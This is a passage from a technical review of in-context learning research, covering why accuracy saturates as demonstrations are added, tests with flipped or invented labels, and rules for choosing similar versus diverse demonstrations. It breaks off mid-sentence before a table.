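Rank-1 training adjusts about 5,800 numbers to make a very restricted change to a single matrix. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 32 raises accuracy by only 0.3 points with prompting, compared with 1.9 with LoRA and 4.2 when all the weights are trained.

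On average, this looks more like training needing more examples to catch up than like prompting failing to use information in the demonstrations. With four examples, prompting is almost ten points ahead of training all the weights. With 32, it is 0.9 points behind, which is a small difference for an experiment with three random splits of the data per task. Rank-1 training also levels off, slightly below prompting. Training all the weights might be clearly ahead with 64 or 128 examples, but Skianis and Likas stopped at 32.

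The averages hide large differences between tasks. With 16 demonstrations, prompting reached 97.0 percent on capitals, while the training methods reached 87 to 89 percent. On doubling, prompting reached 80.6 percent, while the training methods reached about 99 percent or more. With 32 demonstrations, prompting's accuracy on doubling rose only to 81.0 percent.

The doubling task is the best candidate here for a case where Qwen2.5-0.5B fails to use information in its demonstrations, since training on 16 examples brings it to near-perfect accuracy. But the model may have inferred from the prompt that it should double the number and then got the arithmetic wrong. Training could fix the arithmetic without teaching the model anything more about the rule. Two other models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Mistral-7B, reached 100 percent on this task with 16 demonstrations, so the demonstrations were sufficient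 for a more capable model. Stating the rule in the prompt would help test this. If Qwen2.5-0.5B still scored about 81 percent, its difficulty would be with the arithmetic.

Training also gets some extra help in this comparison. Skianis and Likas used 30 more labelled examples to choose the learning rates and stopping points, and these examples never appeared in the prompt. They did not tune the prompting condition in this way, although a better order or choice of demonstrations might have improved it.

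### Comparison with an optimal learner

Training a model's weights can also leave information unused, so it is an imperfect standard. Joo and Klabjan (2025) compared in-context learning with an estimator that has the lowest possible average error in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict points on curves made of sine and cosine waves. Each prompt showed noisy points from a new curve but did not give the number of waves. The optimal estimator averages predictions over every possible number of waves, weighting each number by its probability given the points so far.

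They compared how many demonstrations each method needs to reach a given error target. The transformer reached easy targets with an average of at most about 19 demonstrations, which was up to 1.1 times as many as the optimal estimator needed. The ratio rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for the hardest.

To explain the rise, Joo and Klabjan split the transformer's error into two parts. The first is the error that even the optimal estimator makes, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is the transformer's additional error, or excess, which stopped shrinking after a few demonstrations in their experiments. For example, the optimal error after k demonstrations might be 1/k while the excess stays at 0.005.

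| Target error | Optimal estimator needs | Transformer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.005 | 200 | never gets there |

With few demonstrations, the excess error hardly matters because uncertainty about the curve is much larger. As demonstrations are added, that uncertainty shrinks and the excess makes up most of the remaining error. A learner can therefore go from nearly optimal to inefficient without any change in how it processes demonstrations.

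In the experiments, the transformer's error kept falling as demonstrations were added, so the result is not strictly a plateau. But it does show how a curve can flatten while the prompt still contains useful information. This is stronger evidence for the reading-limit view than the comparison with weight training is, because the optimal estimator makes a better prediction from the same demonstrations.

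Joo and Klabjan argue that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the excess error never drops below some positive level, so it shows what follows from such a floor but not that every model has one. They trained the transformers on prompts of up to 50 demonstrations and tested them on up to 100. This difference may explain some of the loss of efficiency, but the loss had already begun at prompt lengths used in training. Larger transformers and longer training prompts reduced the excess error, but it still did not disappear as demonstrations were added.

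Language models learn from varied text rather than one family of curves, so the ratio of 1.45 is weak evidence about them. Even the good performance with few demonstrations may not carry over to other tasks. The small transformers that Tong and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic were far from optimal after a single informative demonstration.

### Dispersed attention

Many papers attribute plateaus and declines to attention being spread too thinly. Upasani and colleagues suggest that once the demonstrations have identified the pattern, later ones add redundant information, and that competition for attention can then lower accuracy in very long prompts. They offer a similar explanation for the early plateau with worked solutions on graduate-level science questions, but they did not measure attention in either case. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* makes the same suggestion, relying on *Focused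 Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* by Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024).

Yuan and colleagues did test the idea. They start by separating attention to the query from attention to the demonstrations. If D is the sum of the exponentiated scores over all the tokens in the demonstrations, and Q is the same sum over the query, the demonstrations receive the share

> λ = D / (D + Q)

If each demonstration contributes as much as the query, the demonstrations' combined share, λ, is 0.9 with nine demonstrations and 0.99 with 99. The query's share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, even though the query specifies what the model has to answer.

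Yuan and colleagues measured attention in the 2023 model LongChat-7B on a task that involves counting the letter A. The average attention to each query token fell as they added demonstrations. They then kept the number of demonstrations at 100 and added blank spaces after each one. This left the information in the prompt unchanged, but attention to the query fell further, and accuracy also fell.

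They also changed how the model processes demonstrations. Their method ignores the demonstration tokens with the lowest attention scores and splits the demonstrations into batches, each of which the model processes together with the query before the results are combined. Average accuracy over five tasks rose from 51.3 to 56.1 percent for LongChat-7B and from 59.2 to 62.4 percent for Vicuna-7B. Choosing the best number of demonstrations on a validation set raised it only to 52.0 and 59.9 percent. The method's gains therefore didn't come only from avoiding too many demonstrations, which is evidence that the models could make better use of their prompts.

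The evidence that attention is the cause is weaker, because both experiments also changed the distance between the demonstrations and the query, which could explain their results instead. Adding blank spaces makes the prompt longer and moves the demonstrations further from the query. The batching method shortens the distance by adjusting the position numbers so that every batch appears to sit next to the query.

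Gao and Gao's results also suggest that λ need not rise as quickly as the simple calculation implies. Between 12 and 18 demonstrations, the readers kept nearly the same share of attention on the first position and on the matching labels, so the added demonstrations mainly took attention from one another. This is compatible with the results from Yuan and colleagues, who averaged over heads and used up to 100 demonstrations. However, the competition Yuan and colleagues describe is between the demonstrations and the query, while in Gao and Gao's results matching demonstrations compete with one another for a nearly fixed share of attention.

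### Prompt length

Another hypothesis is that saturation comes from the length of the prompt itself. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, found that accuracy often went up and down as they added demonstrations. On one sentiment dataset, a model with 6.7 billion weights scored 71.5 percent with eight demonstrations per class, 83.1 with 16 and 79.8 with 32. They speculate that each new demonstration adds information but also makes the prompt less like the model's pre-training text. Since they measured neither effect, this explanation could fit a curve of any shape.

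Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length outside in-context learning by inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. When they extended the problems from one multiple-choice test to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 exactly, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2 percent. They tested recitation in a separate run, so the model may not have recovered the facts as well while solving the problems.

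Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was only blank space. It fell by a similar amount even when Du and colleagues masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them. Dispersed attention cannot explain that result, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the facts and the question.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 3.9 points for Gemini, but by 67.6 points for Claude 3.5. On school mathematics, Gemini's accuracy rose by 6.2 points. These models date from around 2024, and their results can't be used to predict the size of any loss in current models.

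Length is also an unlikely cause of the early plateaus. The 32 word pairs that Skianis and Likas used take up a few hundred tokens, far fewer than the 7,000 to 30,000 at which Du and colleagues measured losses. Length is a more plausible factor in the Banking77 and translation experiments, whose longest prompts contained from about 100,000 to a million tokens. But even in those prompts, demonstrations differ from filler because they carry information and some of them are always close to the query.

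The experiment with blank spaces varies the length of the prompt without changing the information in it. It would be more informative about saturation to keep the length fixed and replace some of the later demonstrations with filler or copies of earlier ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the later demonstrations were not helping, although fine-tuning or another learner would still be needed to show that they contained usable information. If accuracy fell, they were still helping, and a flat curve would mean that the harm from a longer prompt had cancelled out their benefit.

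## Whether demonstrations can teach what pre-training did not

The first explanation of saturation assumes that demonstrations teach a model nothing new about its task. To test this, researchers have changed the labels, the inputs or the rule so that the model can't do the task using only what it learned in pre-training.

A model that learns to label favourable film reviews "blorp" and unfavourable ones "dax" has only learned new names for a distinction it already makes, as in Pan and colleagues' tests with abstract labels. If the labels instead show which of two unknown critics wrote each review, the model has to learn a new distinction by working out from the demonstrations how the critics' writing differs.

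Most tests with arbitrary labels use readable inputs and familiar classes, so they only show whether a model can learn new names for those classes. Classes that differ subtly require the model to learn a new distinction, and there is much less evidence that demonstrations can teach one.

### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels is a hard test of whether a model can learn new names for classes, because each label's new meaning contradicts its old one. Every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative", and the model has to apply the same flipped labels to the query.

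In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. With flipped labels, large models did better than guessing, so they had partly learned the new meanings. But they remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels, and this gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. The arbitrary labels A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels but harder than ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations could not fully overcome preferences from pre-training.

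Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, using longer prompts and a stronger model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 2,048 demonstrations of sentiment classification on financial news, with the three labels rotated so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". Accuracy was far below its level with ordinary labels when there were few demonstrations, but came close to that level when there were many. The model's confidence first fell and then rose sharply, as one would expect if the model had to give up the old meanings before adopting the new ones. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw was therefore not a general limit of in-context learning, although it is unclear whether the longer prompts or the better model made the difference.

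Small models have given mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight demonstrations with flipped labels. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels 52.6 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels, and cites an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

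Measured against the true labels, the model's accuracy on sentiment fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 after eight, so more demonstrations might have completed the reversal. The question in the prompt was also still about the review's sentiment, which contradicted the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the tested models learned flipped labels, including two with little more than a billion weights, so small size alone does not prevent a model from learning them.

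One of Krishna Kumar's results supports the view that demonstrations identify a known task. When the model had to decide whether two questions were duplicates, its accuracy was 40.6 percent without demonstrations, 78.4 percent with eight correctly labeled ones and 71.6 percent with eight whose labels were all wrong. As in Min and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain must have come from something other than correct labels.

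### Demonstrations near the query count for more

Kossen and colleagues also changed the meaning of the labels partway through a prompt. Some prompts had a run of ordinary labels followed by an equally long run of flipped ones, some had the reverse, and others alternated. All three kinds of prompt contained equal evidence for each meaning, but the models tended to favour whichever meaning came last.

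Following the latest rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person who noticed the change might do the same. But it shows that the models' answers don't depend only on how many demonstrations support each rule. If the models also favour recent demonstrations when the rule stays the same, the early ones lose influence as the prompt grows, which could help flatten the curve.

In these experiments too, accuracy did not reflect all of the learning. On film reviews with ordinary labels, the Falcon models' accuracy levelled off quickly, while the probability they gave to the right label kept rising. Replacing the labels with random ones changed these probabilities more clearly than it did accuracy, and the effect grew with the number of demonstrations.

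### Invented names for pictures

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports a similar test on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models sorted pictures into four classes, first with natural names such as "cat" and then with invented ones such as "blorp". Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

Four commercial models, Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, learned the invented names. Their accuracy on photographs rose as Rostami added demonstrations, reaching between 0.50 and 0.89 at k = 8, depending on the model. With natural names, however, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 0.88 without demonstrations to 0.12 with four, and then only partly recovered, while the other three models had no such drop.

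Rostami calls such a fall "in-context collapse" and attributes it to demonstrations that conflict with what the model has learned. This explanation is puzzling here, because a photograph of a cat labelled "cat" agrees with what the model has learned. The comparison with invented names is also imperfect, because Rostami gave a stricter instruction to answer in one word for those names, after finding that the commercial models tended to answer at length. An accuracy of 0.12 is below chance, so unusable answers may account for some of the fall. The result with natural names also comes from a single run on at most 40 pictures, although a drop of 76 points is too large to be due to chance.

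Results for smaller open models are more detailed. The table shows four of the eleven that Rostami tested, with their accuracy on photographs with no demonstrations and with the most demonstrations used in the main comparison.

| Model | Demonstrations | Natural names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 8 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.24 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 → 16 | 0.96 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.80 |
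| SmolVLM-2B | 0 → 8 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0 → 16 | 0.94 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.35 |

Of the eleven models, only the two larger Qwen models clearly learned the invented names. SmolVLM-2B's accuracy with natural names stayed fairly steady, but not because it had learned from the demonstrations. A flat curve can therefore come from a model that makes little use of its prompt.

Most of Qwen2-VL-2B's drop in accuracy came with the first demonstration, which cut its accuracy with natural names from 0.94 to 0.43. With that one demonstration, 83 percent of the model's answers repeated the demonstration's label. All its answers were valid labels, so formatting errors did not cause the drop.

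Qwen2-VL-7B, by contrast, learned gradually. Its accuracy with invented names rose from 0.31 at two demonstrations to 0.57 at four, 0.72 at eight and 0.80 at 16. Part of the slow start is unavoidable, because two demonstrations can name at most two of the four classes.

Rostami then trained an adapter, about 1 percent of the weights, in the early and middle parts of Qwen2-VL-2B, using only pictures of shapes with invented names. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy with invented names rose from about chance to 0.99 on shapes and 0.71 on photographs, even though the adapter's training included no photographs. The demonstrations contained enough information, but the original model failed to use it. For this model, the third explanation of saturation fits better than the other two.

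These results still concern new names for distinctions that most of the models already had, since those models could name the shapes and photographs accurately without any demonstrations.

### Inputs that contradict what the model expects

An experimenter can also change the inputs, rather than the labels, so that the familiar answer is wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers two, the usual number for a peacock. The other tasks concerned colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects.

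The demonstrations were other pictures from the same task with their correct answers, mixing ordinary and altered pictures where possible. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights gained 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the answer format, since learning the format alone should have helped with both kinds of picture.

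The demonstrations may have taught these models to count legs, or they may have made the models use the image instead of relying on what they had learned about peacocks. Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking the parts of the image representation that identified the animal, without giving any demonstrations. Counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 for Gemma-4 31B, more than when they blocked the same number of random parts. The models evidently already had some ability to count, which their expectations about the animal had been suppressing.

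Demonstrations did not reliably help when the ability itself was weak. Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no familiar answer to override. Sixteen demonstrations improved accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. There were only 50 pictures per count, so a drop at any one count could be chance, but the models did not show the consistent gain that the researchers had found with altered pictures. On these tasks, demonstrations seem to have changed which ability the model used without strengthening a weak one.

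Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, replaced many of the input's words using a fixed code, so the model could not simply read the text. "Love", for example, always became "today". For comparison, they replaced the same words with random ones each time, which left no code to learn. Any advantage of the fixed code must come from regularities the model picked up from the prompt.

On product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8 percent with the fixed code and 63.1 percent with random replacement when given five demonstrations, a gap of 4.7 points. With 50 demonstrations, it scored 82.6 and 72.5 percent, a gap of 10.1 points. On a sentence-completion task, the gap never exceeded 3.4 points and was only 0.8 points with 50 demonstrations. The gaps were no larger for Llama 3.1 70B.

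The model may have decoded "today" as "love", or it may have learned directly that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive. Either way, it learned a link that it is very unlikely to have learned in pre-training. But much of the vocabulary was unchanged, and the distinction between praise and complaint was still familiar. The demonstrations were also chosen to contain the query's replaced words, which made learning easier.

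### How many tasks pre-training must contain

Linear regression offers a cleaner test, because an experimenter can list every rule in the training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on prompts generated from a limited number of linear rules, then tested them on new rules.

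Suppose a model assumes that only its training rules exist. The best it can do is to average those rules, giving each one a weight proportional to

> exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the rule's total squared error on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Ridge regression, by contrast, allows any set of weights.

For example, suppose the training rules are y = x and y = 3x, the true rule is y = 5x, and σ² is 0.25. If every demonstration is 1 → 5, the first model settles on y = 3x, the closer of its two rules, and predicts 3 for x = 1 however many demonstrations it is given. Ridge regression predicts 4.0 after one demonstration, 4.7 after four and 4.9 after 16. The first model plateaus at a wrong answer even though the demonstrations are enough to find the right one.

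Raventós and colleagues used rules with eight input numbers and up to 16 examples per prompt. Transformers trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the first model, doing well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. As the number of training rules grew, they behaved more like ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more prompts from the same rules made a transformer rely more on those rules if their number was below the threshold, but made it better at new rules if their number was above it. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible rules grows much faster.

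This counts against a strict version of the first explanation. A transformer restricted to its training rules would have predicted its training data slightly better, yet above the threshold the transformers learned a more general method. However, each new rule was linear, like the rules the transformers had trained on, so one could equally say that they recognised the family of rules and used the demonstrations to find the new rule's weights.

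The threshold is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. Tong and colleagues show in theory that a model can also carry out a task absent from pre-training if the task breaks down into steps the model already knows, though errors accumulate from step to step.

### Evidence for new distinctions

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a new distinction from demonstrations by asking them which of two of the paper's authors had written each of a set of private messages between the two. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned this distinction in pre-training. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2's accuracy rose with model size and with the number of demonstrations.

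This is good evidence that demonstrations can teach a new distinction. But the two writers may differ in topics, punctuation or message length, all of which a language model can already represent. In that case, the models only had to discover which of these familiar features mattered. Kossen and colleagues did not identify the features the models used, so the result doesn't show how subtle a difference models can learn.

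Agarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on a task without natural language. Each input was a list of 16, 32 or 64 random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and a linear rule divided the lists into two classes. On lists of 64 numbers, the model was 21 points more accurate with 512 demonstrations per class than with a short prompt. Since the datasets were randomly generated, the model must have learned the division from the prompt. Its accuracy roughly followed that of a simple method that finds the five closest demonstrations and takes a majority vote of their labels.

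A model that labels inputs by their closeness to the demonstrations will struggle when the classes are nearly alike. Suppose each input has 100 irrelevant features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one relevant feature that is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The squared distance between two inputs averages 200 if they belong to the same class and 204 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 28 in both cases. The closest demonstration is therefore only slightly more likely to have the right label than the wrong one. To do well, the model has to learn which feature matters and ignore the rest.

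Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, using strings of random words. In one task, the label depended on which of two marker words a string contained, and the model had to learn the markers and their labels from the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent as the number of irrelevant words in each string increased.

| Irrelevant words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
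|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 99.4 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 82.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.7 | 71.8 |

The strings were random, so neither model could have memorised the task. When there were no irrelevant words, a model only had to look up the marker and copy its label. When there were ten, only one word in eleven determined the answer, and accuracy fell a long way towards the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels. The marker still predicted the label perfectly, which subtle differences between real texts usually do not.

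In a second task, the model had to give the word at a fixed position in a string of four. Llama 3.1 8B was right 88 percent of the time for the first position and 99 percent for the last, but only 40 and 34 percent for the second and third. Picking one of the four words at random would be right 25 percent of the time. Even simple copying of random sequences became less accurate when the words were rare in ordinary text. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a procedure that works on any input. Both models are well behind the best models of 2026, which may do better on all these tasks.

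New information in a prompt can also go unused until demonstrations show how to use it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models read a random walk through a grid whose squares were named after fruits, then answered questions such as which fruit was two steps to the right of another. Worked examples from grids with the same layout but differently placed fruits improved their answers. However, the models' internal representation of the grid was equally good regardless of how many examples they received. They had learned the new arrangement from the walk, and the demonstrations helped them use it.

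It is much less clear whether demonstrations can teach a feature the model does not represent at all. Gao and Gao's models never learned from short prompts whether a word had an even number of some feature. Agarwal and colleagues did see progress on a related task. Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 binary digits and had to state after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. With 8,192 demonstrations, it got the whole sequence right 36 percentage points more often than with a short prompt. However, the labels were the words "Odd" and "Even", which hint at a rule the model probably knew from pre-training. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary labels would show how much of the gain depended on that hint.

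## Whether diverse demonstrations beat similar ones

If demonstrations can supply information that a model lacks, accuracy should depend on which ones the prompt contains. Similarity retrieval picks examples that resemble the query, and these often resemble one another, so several may contain the same information. More varied examples avoid this repetition, but some may be barely relevant to the query.

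### Four selection rules

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Zhao and Huang, compares four ways of choosing k demonstrations from a pool of labelled examples. The simplest is to choose at random. Another, which they call TopK, chooses the k examples most similar to the query, measured by the cosine similarity cos(x, q) between an example x and the query q.

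Div first builds a varied subset of the pool and uses the same subset for every query. It starts from a random example and repeatedly adds the one with the highest

> diversity(x, S) = 1 − the average of cos(x, s) over every s in S

where S is the set so far. It then takes the k examples in the subset that are closest to the query. A small subset gives more variety, while a subset as large as the pool gives the same result as TopK.

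TopK-Div picks demonstrations one at a time for each query. It starts with the closest example, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest

> score(x) = α × cos(x, q) + (1 − α) × diversity(x, S)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives TopK.

Suppose each input has up to five features, each written as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The answer is the sum of the weights of the features present. The weights are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5, but the model isn't given them. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), so the right answer is 10. The prompt has room for two demonstrations.

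| Candidate | Label | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.87 | – |
| B: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 11 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| C: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

TopK selects A and B. Neither has the fourth feature, so the prompt gives no information about that feature's weight. The minimum-norm solution sets the weight to zero and predicts 6.

TopK-Div with α = 0.5 also starts with A. B then scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.44, and C scores 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, so it adds C. The query is exactly A plus C, so their labels give the right answer, 6 + 4 = 10. If α were above about 0.78, the rule would pick B instead.

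A determinantal point process scores a whole set of examples. It computes the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between the set's members, which is large when the members differ and zero when two are identical. For two examples with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². To favour relevant examples too, the determinant can be multiplied by the square of each example's similarity to the query. A and B then score 0.11, B and C score 0.14, and A and C score 0.19, so this method selects A and C, as TopK-Div does.

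Coverage-based selection looks for a set that covers all of the query's features, but such a set can still lead to a wrong answer. A and C cover the query, and so do B and C, but B and C are the worse pair. From them, the minimum-norm solution gives 12.25, because B's label also includes the fifth feature, which the query lacks.

### Two theorems about diversity

Xiao, Zhao and Huang proved that TopK-Div beats TopK on two families of problems like this one. They assume the model gives the minimum-norm answer, the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, the prompt contains two demonstrations, and the pool contains every permitted demonstration.

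In the first theorem, the query has l of 2l possible features, where l is even and at least 200. Each demonstration has l/2 of those 2l features and l/2 others that no query has, so it can cover at most half of the query. Many candidates cover exactly half and are equally close to the query. If TopK picks two of these at random, they cover about three quarters of the query on average. TopK-Div picks a second demonstration that covers the missing half and is just as close to the query as the first, so its expected squared error is lower than TopK's for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

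In the second theorem, each demonstration has l − 1 of the 2l relevant features and one irrelevant feature, and l is at least 3. Two demonstrations can now cover the query easily, but TopK-Div still has the lower expected error if α is at least 1 − 1/l, because it chooses demonstrations with different irrelevant features. When l is 3, the answer includes 0.5 times the weight of each irrelevant feature if the two differ, but 0.8 times the weight if both demonstrations have the same one, which makes the answer depend more on a feature the query does not contain.

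Xiao, Zhao and Huang call this a benefit beyond coverage and state that, in the second theorem, both rules cover the whole query. But TopK can pick two demonstrations that miss the same feature. When l is 3 and TopK breaks ties at random, this happens about 29 percent of the time, so some of the advantage comes from coverage. The theorem also doesn't apply to their experiments, which used α = 0.5, because 1 − 1/l is always at least two thirds.

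### How the rules compared on real tasks

In their main experiments, Xiao, Zhao and Huang used three models from 2024 with seven to nine billion weights, a general-purpose encoder and a subset of 100 examples for Div. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations. Each figure averages ten random selections or, for rules that always select the same examples, ten orderings of those examples.

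| Task | Random | TopK | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| GeoQuery (turning geography questions into database queries) | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
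| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| SciQ (science questions with a passage) | 74.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

Xiao, Zhao and Huang conclude that diversity helps most on harder tasks, but the evidence varies from task to task. On GSM8K, the four rules are within about half a point of one another, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs of a single rule.

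GeoQuery is the clearest success for mixing similarity with diversity. TopK-Div beat TopK by 8 points with Llama, 9 with Gemma-2-9B and 11 with Mistral-7B. The worked example suggests that the most similar demonstrations can miss part of what a question requires. "How many rivers cross the largest state?" needs a database query that counts rivers and also finds the largest state, but the closest stored questions might all count rivers in a named state. Demonstrations still need to be relevant as well as varied. Random selection scored only 12.5 percent, and Div did far worse than TopK, probably because its subset leaves out five sixths of the pool of 600, including many of the most relevant examples.

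On SQuAD, random selection did as well as Div, and TopK-Div did no better than TopK, which suggests that the gain comes from avoiding similar examples rather than from diversity. Results with a single demonstration support this, since one demonstration cannot be diverse. A random demonstration beat the most similar one by 1.6 points with Llama, 2.3 with Gemma and 2.8 with Mistral. With four demonstrations, the gaps were 2.4, 2.4 and 1.7 points, so most of the disadvantage of similar examples was already present with one.

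Xiao, Zhao and Huang suspected that passages resembling the query's passage draw the model towards irrelevant details. To test this, they used another model to remove text that did not bear on the answer. When they trimmed the passages in both the demonstrations and the queries, the gap between random and similar examples for Llama disappeared with one demonstration and fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points with four. This supports their suspicion, and also means that an encoder that ignored irrelevant text might make similarity retrieval work better here.

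They also varied α on two smaller models. Settings that favoured similarity did slightly better on sentiment, and settings that favoured diversity did slightly better on SQuAD and SciQ. The average differences were about half a point or less, so α mattered little on these tasks.

### Hard queries and unfamiliar examples

They also claim that diversity helps more on harder queries. They fine-tuned each model on GeoQuery and called a test question hard if the fine-tuned model got it wrong. On average, TopK-Div beat TopK by 5.1 points on easy questions and 10.7 on hard ones.

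However, the models had made more mistakes on the hard questions, so they had more room to improve there. For Llama, TopK-Div raised accuracy from 79.3 to 83.7 percent on easy questions and from 51.5 to 62.1 percent on hard ones, removing a little over a fifth of the errors in each case. For Gemma, it removed 21 percent of the errors on easy questions and 25 percent on hard ones. As a share of errors removed, then, diversity helped about equally on both kinds of question. On SQuAD, TopK-Div lost 0.9 points on easy questions and gained 2.2 on hard ones, which fits the claim better, though the differences are small.

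Diversity might also help when the stored examples come from a different source than the queries, because the closest example may then not be very relevant. With Llama on SST-2, TopK led TopK-Div by 1.5 points when the demonstrations were also SST-2 film reviews. When the demonstrations were Amazon product reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 89.5 and 89.6 percent. Div dropped further than TopK, from 91.9 to 86.6 percent, so greater variety did not always protect against the change of source. With Gemma, however, Div scored highest on the same test.

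In mathematics, Xiao, Zhao and Huang took their queries from PRM800K, a harder set of problems than GSM8K. The averages in their table are too high because they divided the sum of eight results (four models at two shot counts) by six. The correct averages are below.

| Source of demonstrations | Random | TopK | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, like the queries | 46.4 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
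| GSM8K, easier problems | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

Selecting similar demonstrations beat random selection by about two points when the pool contained problems of the same kind, but not when it held only easier ones. TopK-Div matched TopK in both cases. With the easier demonstrations, Div beat TopK by 0.9 points, a small advantage on a test of 500 problems.

### Where other studies agree and disagree

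Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* that whether diversity or similarity is the better criterion depends on the task. They gave GPT-3.5 four demonstrations and tested it on 100 questions per dataset. Random demonstrations did better on CommonsenseQA (79% against 76%), while similar ones did better on news topics (90% against 88%) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (85% against 84%). These gaps are one to three questions, far too few to establish a difference.

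The comparison also gave random selection an advantage. Qin and colleagues ran both methods three times and took a majority vote. Random selection drew new demonstrations for each run, so its vote combined answers based on up to twelve examples, while similarity retrieval used the same four every time.

One of their cases does show that similar demonstrations can mislead a model. The query was about what would be hardest to dust, and all four retrieved demonstrations were about dust. The answer to the last demonstration was "most buildings", which was also an option for the query. GPT-3.5 chose it, although the right answer was "attic". With unrelated demonstrations, it answered correctly.

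*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* provides a larger comparison. In this 2025 paper, Kweon, Kang and colleagues tested a determinantal method called CEIL and a coverage method called Set-BSR alongside their own method, TopicK. TopicK estimates which topics the query needs, which topics each example covers and how well the model already answers questions on each topic. It scores an example by the sum, over the topics not yet covered, of

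> need × coverage / the model's existing knowledge

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

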